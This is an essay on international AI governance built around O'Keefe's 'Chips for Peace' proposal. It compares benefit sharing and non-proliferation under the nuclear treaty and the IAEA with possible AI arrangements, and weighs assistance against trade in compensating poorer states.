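The safety rules would cover only catastrophic risks. Developers would test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and models without such capabilities would fall outside the agreement. Governments would find the developers by monitoring companies that provide very large amounts of computing power. A central organisation would set standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Experts and other members would then check whether that member had done so.

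The states that gain most from AI would have to contribute to programmes for other members, especially those in the Global South. Recipients could choose from options including cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power to run them, training and cash. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. This threat is credible because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain.

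O'Keefe gives several reasons for sharing, which imply different amounts. Sharing can compensate states for the burden of regulation and non-proliferation, and it can make membership more attractive than what China offers. He also considers it a moral imperative to use AI's gains to lift the whole world economy. Suppose joining costs a country $10 million a year, and a rival offers it $15 million a year to stay out. Compensation would be $10 million, but the coalition would have to pay more than $25 million to make joining the better choice. Shared prosperity might require far more than either amount, and only compensation is limited by what the country gave up.

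### The promise in Article IV

O'Keefe's title comes from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's speech to the United Nations in December 1953. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, and prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty let the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being. All other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections.

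They received two main promises in return. In Article VI, every member promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. In Article IV, members recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and agreed to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Members able to help also agreed to cooperate in developing peaceful uses, taking into account the needs of developing countries.

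The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the main channel for this help. It trains doctors and physicists, supplies equipment for treating cancer, and helps farmers control insects with radiation. In the 1990s, it helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly from its main island by releasing sterilised males.

Members agree on a yearly target for the programme's fund, but contributions are voluntary. In the early 2020s the target was around €90 million for some 150 countries and territories, or about €600,000 each. Most of the money for inspections comes from a regular budget to which every member must contribute. Developing countries have complained about this difference for decades and asked for technical cooperation money that is "sufficient, assured and predictable".

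Their complaint is hard to settle because Article IV sets no measurable target. The IAEA can check the recipients' side of the bargain in kilograms. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb. There is no similar figure for "the fullest possible exchange". However much donors give, they can say it was all that was possible, and recipients can point to another hospital without a radiotherapy machine. The ozone fund's list of costs and three-year budgets give both sides much more specific terms to hold each other to.

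Sharing technology also created dangers. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. Many developing countries regard its restrictions as a breach of Article IV, while the exporters consider them necessary to keep the rest of the treaty working.

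### Where the nuclear analogy fails

O'Keefe accepts that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. But nuclear suppliers can often provide the benefits without the dangerous material, because power stations can run on uranium that is unsuitable for bombs and radiotherapy machines need none. This is harder with chips, because a data centre that runs diagnostic software for clinics could also train a dangerous model. The closest equivalent to supplying a radiotherapy machine is probably giving access to a model on the developer's own computers, where the developer can watch for misuse.

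Thresholds are also less stable for AI. The amount of uranium needed for a simple bomb has hardly changed since 1968, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year. A limit of 760 H100s will therefore allow much more dangerous work in 2030 than in 2026. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but that would restrict more and more ordinary users.

Inspectors also cannot account for a model by checking for missing stock, as they could if someone stole 25 kilograms of uranium, because a thief can copy the model's weights and leave the original in place. O'Keefe points out that nuclear inspection took decades to develop and that AI will need new methods. Developers may one day be able to prove how they used their chips without revealing their secrets, but nobody knows whether such methods would withstand a determined state.

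O'Keefe thinks his proposal would work best if private companies keep doing most frontier AI development. States may be willing to regulate companies but are less likely to regulate their own military projects. The nuclear treaty had a similar weakness, since the five nuclear-armed states placed far fewer restrictions on themselves than on everyone else.

Exclusion could also do more harm with AI than with nuclear power. Many countries have become rich without nuclear power, but few could do without AI if it becomes as widely useful as electricity. The threat of expulsion would then be more effective, but also much harder to justify to the people who would suffer from it.

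### Sharing benefits and sharing power

The debate since O'Keefe's proposal has partly been about how much a leading state would have to give up. A state shares benefits when it gives others something useful, such as money for power lines or access to a medical model, without much changing their relative power. It shares power when the gift lets the recipient act against the state's wishes or influence its decisions, as would unmonitored use of its best model or a vote on whether to release the next one. The difference is one of degree, because a large enough payment can also buy power.

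Benefits may be enough for a country that has little to give up. They are unlikely to persuade a state to stop its own advanced AI programme if, as in Stafford and Trager's model, the leader could stop providing them once it was far enough ahead. The weaker state would want something it could keep or use to protect itself. O'Keefe worries instead that a recipient might take chips and model weights and then leave the agreement. He therefore wants benefits that strengthen recipients but are "robust to their defection".

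These aims conflict, because a recipient can't rely on a benefit that the leader can withdraw. Exchanging small steps would help, since neither side would ever have much at risk. The leader could also place money with a third party that pays it out as the recipient complies. This works for money but much less well for access to a model, because only the leader can provide it.

Oxford researchers and others have tried to combine sharing and restriction in a single scheme. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Chips for Peace* instead treats non-proliferation as a separate commitment, which sharing helps to compensate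 for.

The Oxford definition has the advantage of making safety a limit on every gift, whether or not the recipient has signed an agreement. But its pillars can conflict. Money rarely spreads a dangerous capability directly, while chips and training methods might. In the podcast interview *Sam Manning on Benefits Sharing in the Context of AI* (Frazier, Manning and Patja, 2024), Manning made a similar point, saying that sharing resources or models would conflict with leading countries' wish to preserve their lead. He gave export controls as an example. A donor under the Oxford scheme would therefore be tempted to rely on cash and cheap access and to postpone technology transfer.

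Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing with Teddy Tawil, propose a different coalition, one in which democracies would lead the construction of AI infrastructure. They argue that not even the United States can build enough alone, so members would pool their land, electricity, capital and places in the chip supply chain. They expect an AI race led by authoritarian states to cause more accidents, because such governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures.

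Their figures also show that permission to buy chips may achieve little. Australia, Italy and South Korea were among the 18 favoured allies in the Diffusion Framework, but in June 2026 none of them had a publicly known major AI chip cluster in operation. A coalition could help such countries build faster, and each has something to contribute. But an alliance that chooses members for what they can contribute has no reason to invite a small, poor country with an unreliable electricity grid.

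### Assistance or trade

Help given to states on the condition that they act safely can still be assistance rather than a trade. For example, the donor of a radiotherapy machine requires the hospital to keep the radioactive source locked up so that the gift doesn't injure anyone. A good test is whether the donor would still help if the recipient had nothing to give up. If not, the donor is trading help for a concession.

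By this test, the Diffusion Framework was a trade. Buyers paid for their chips, and governments that gave assurances could get a larger allocation. The IAEA's technical cooperation is closer to assistance, because it equips cancer wards in countries that were never likely to build a bomb. It even helps Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Chips for Peace* mixes the two, because O'Keefe's concern for shared prosperity would apply to any poor country, but his main programme is for members.

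A trade that makes both sides safer is acceptable, and a state that gives up a valuable project deserves payment even if it is rich. But these payments depend on bargaining power rather than need. Suppose the leaders would pay $1 billion a year for restraint by a state with a one-in-ten chance of building a dangerous model. If they pay in proportion to the danger, a state with a one-in-100,000 chance would get $100,000 a year, even if many of its people lacked a doctor.

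A state can also get a better offer by becoming more dangerous. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors, worth several billion dollars, for North Korea in return for a freeze on its plutonium programme. Poor countries that had never started a weapons programme received no comparable offer. The deal later collapsed and nobody finished the reactors, though it may still have been worth making. An AI agreement could reduce the incentive to become more dangerous by refusing to pay for projects that began after a fixed date, as the ozone fund did with new factories.

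Few states have nothing to offer. A country that can't build dangerous AI today may be able to in ten years, as costs fall, so its promise not to has some value now. It can also refuse to host developers who want to escape regulation elsewhere. The nuclear treaty would be much weaker if only countries with nuclear industries had joined. These are good reasons to admit every willing state, but they don't ensure that the poorest states would receive more than a token sum.

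Some excluded countries have a claim to compensation that doesn't depend on what they can offer. If a coalition blocks chip sales to a country to protect the rest of the world, that country is worse off for the sake of other people's safety. If its government has done nothing to cause the danger, the coalition owes it compensation, perhaps as access to a model on the coalition's own machines. The amount owed would grow only while the restriction lasted. A country that could never afford the chips would have no such claim, because the controls don't affect it.

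Such a country has to rely on ordinary assistance. A coalition could provide it by setting aside a fixed share of its members' contributions and distributing that money according to need before negotiating anything else. The states with the most to trade would object because they would get less. But if the coalition left the money in the general pool, those states would probably bargain for most of it.

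The coalition should also separate the benefits it can withdraw as punishment from those it shouldn't. If a government secretly trains a dangerous model, the coalition has a strong reason to stop sending it chips. Cutting off a diagnostic tool that runs on the developer's computers would do almost nothing to stop the project, and would take the tool away from patients who had broken no agreement.
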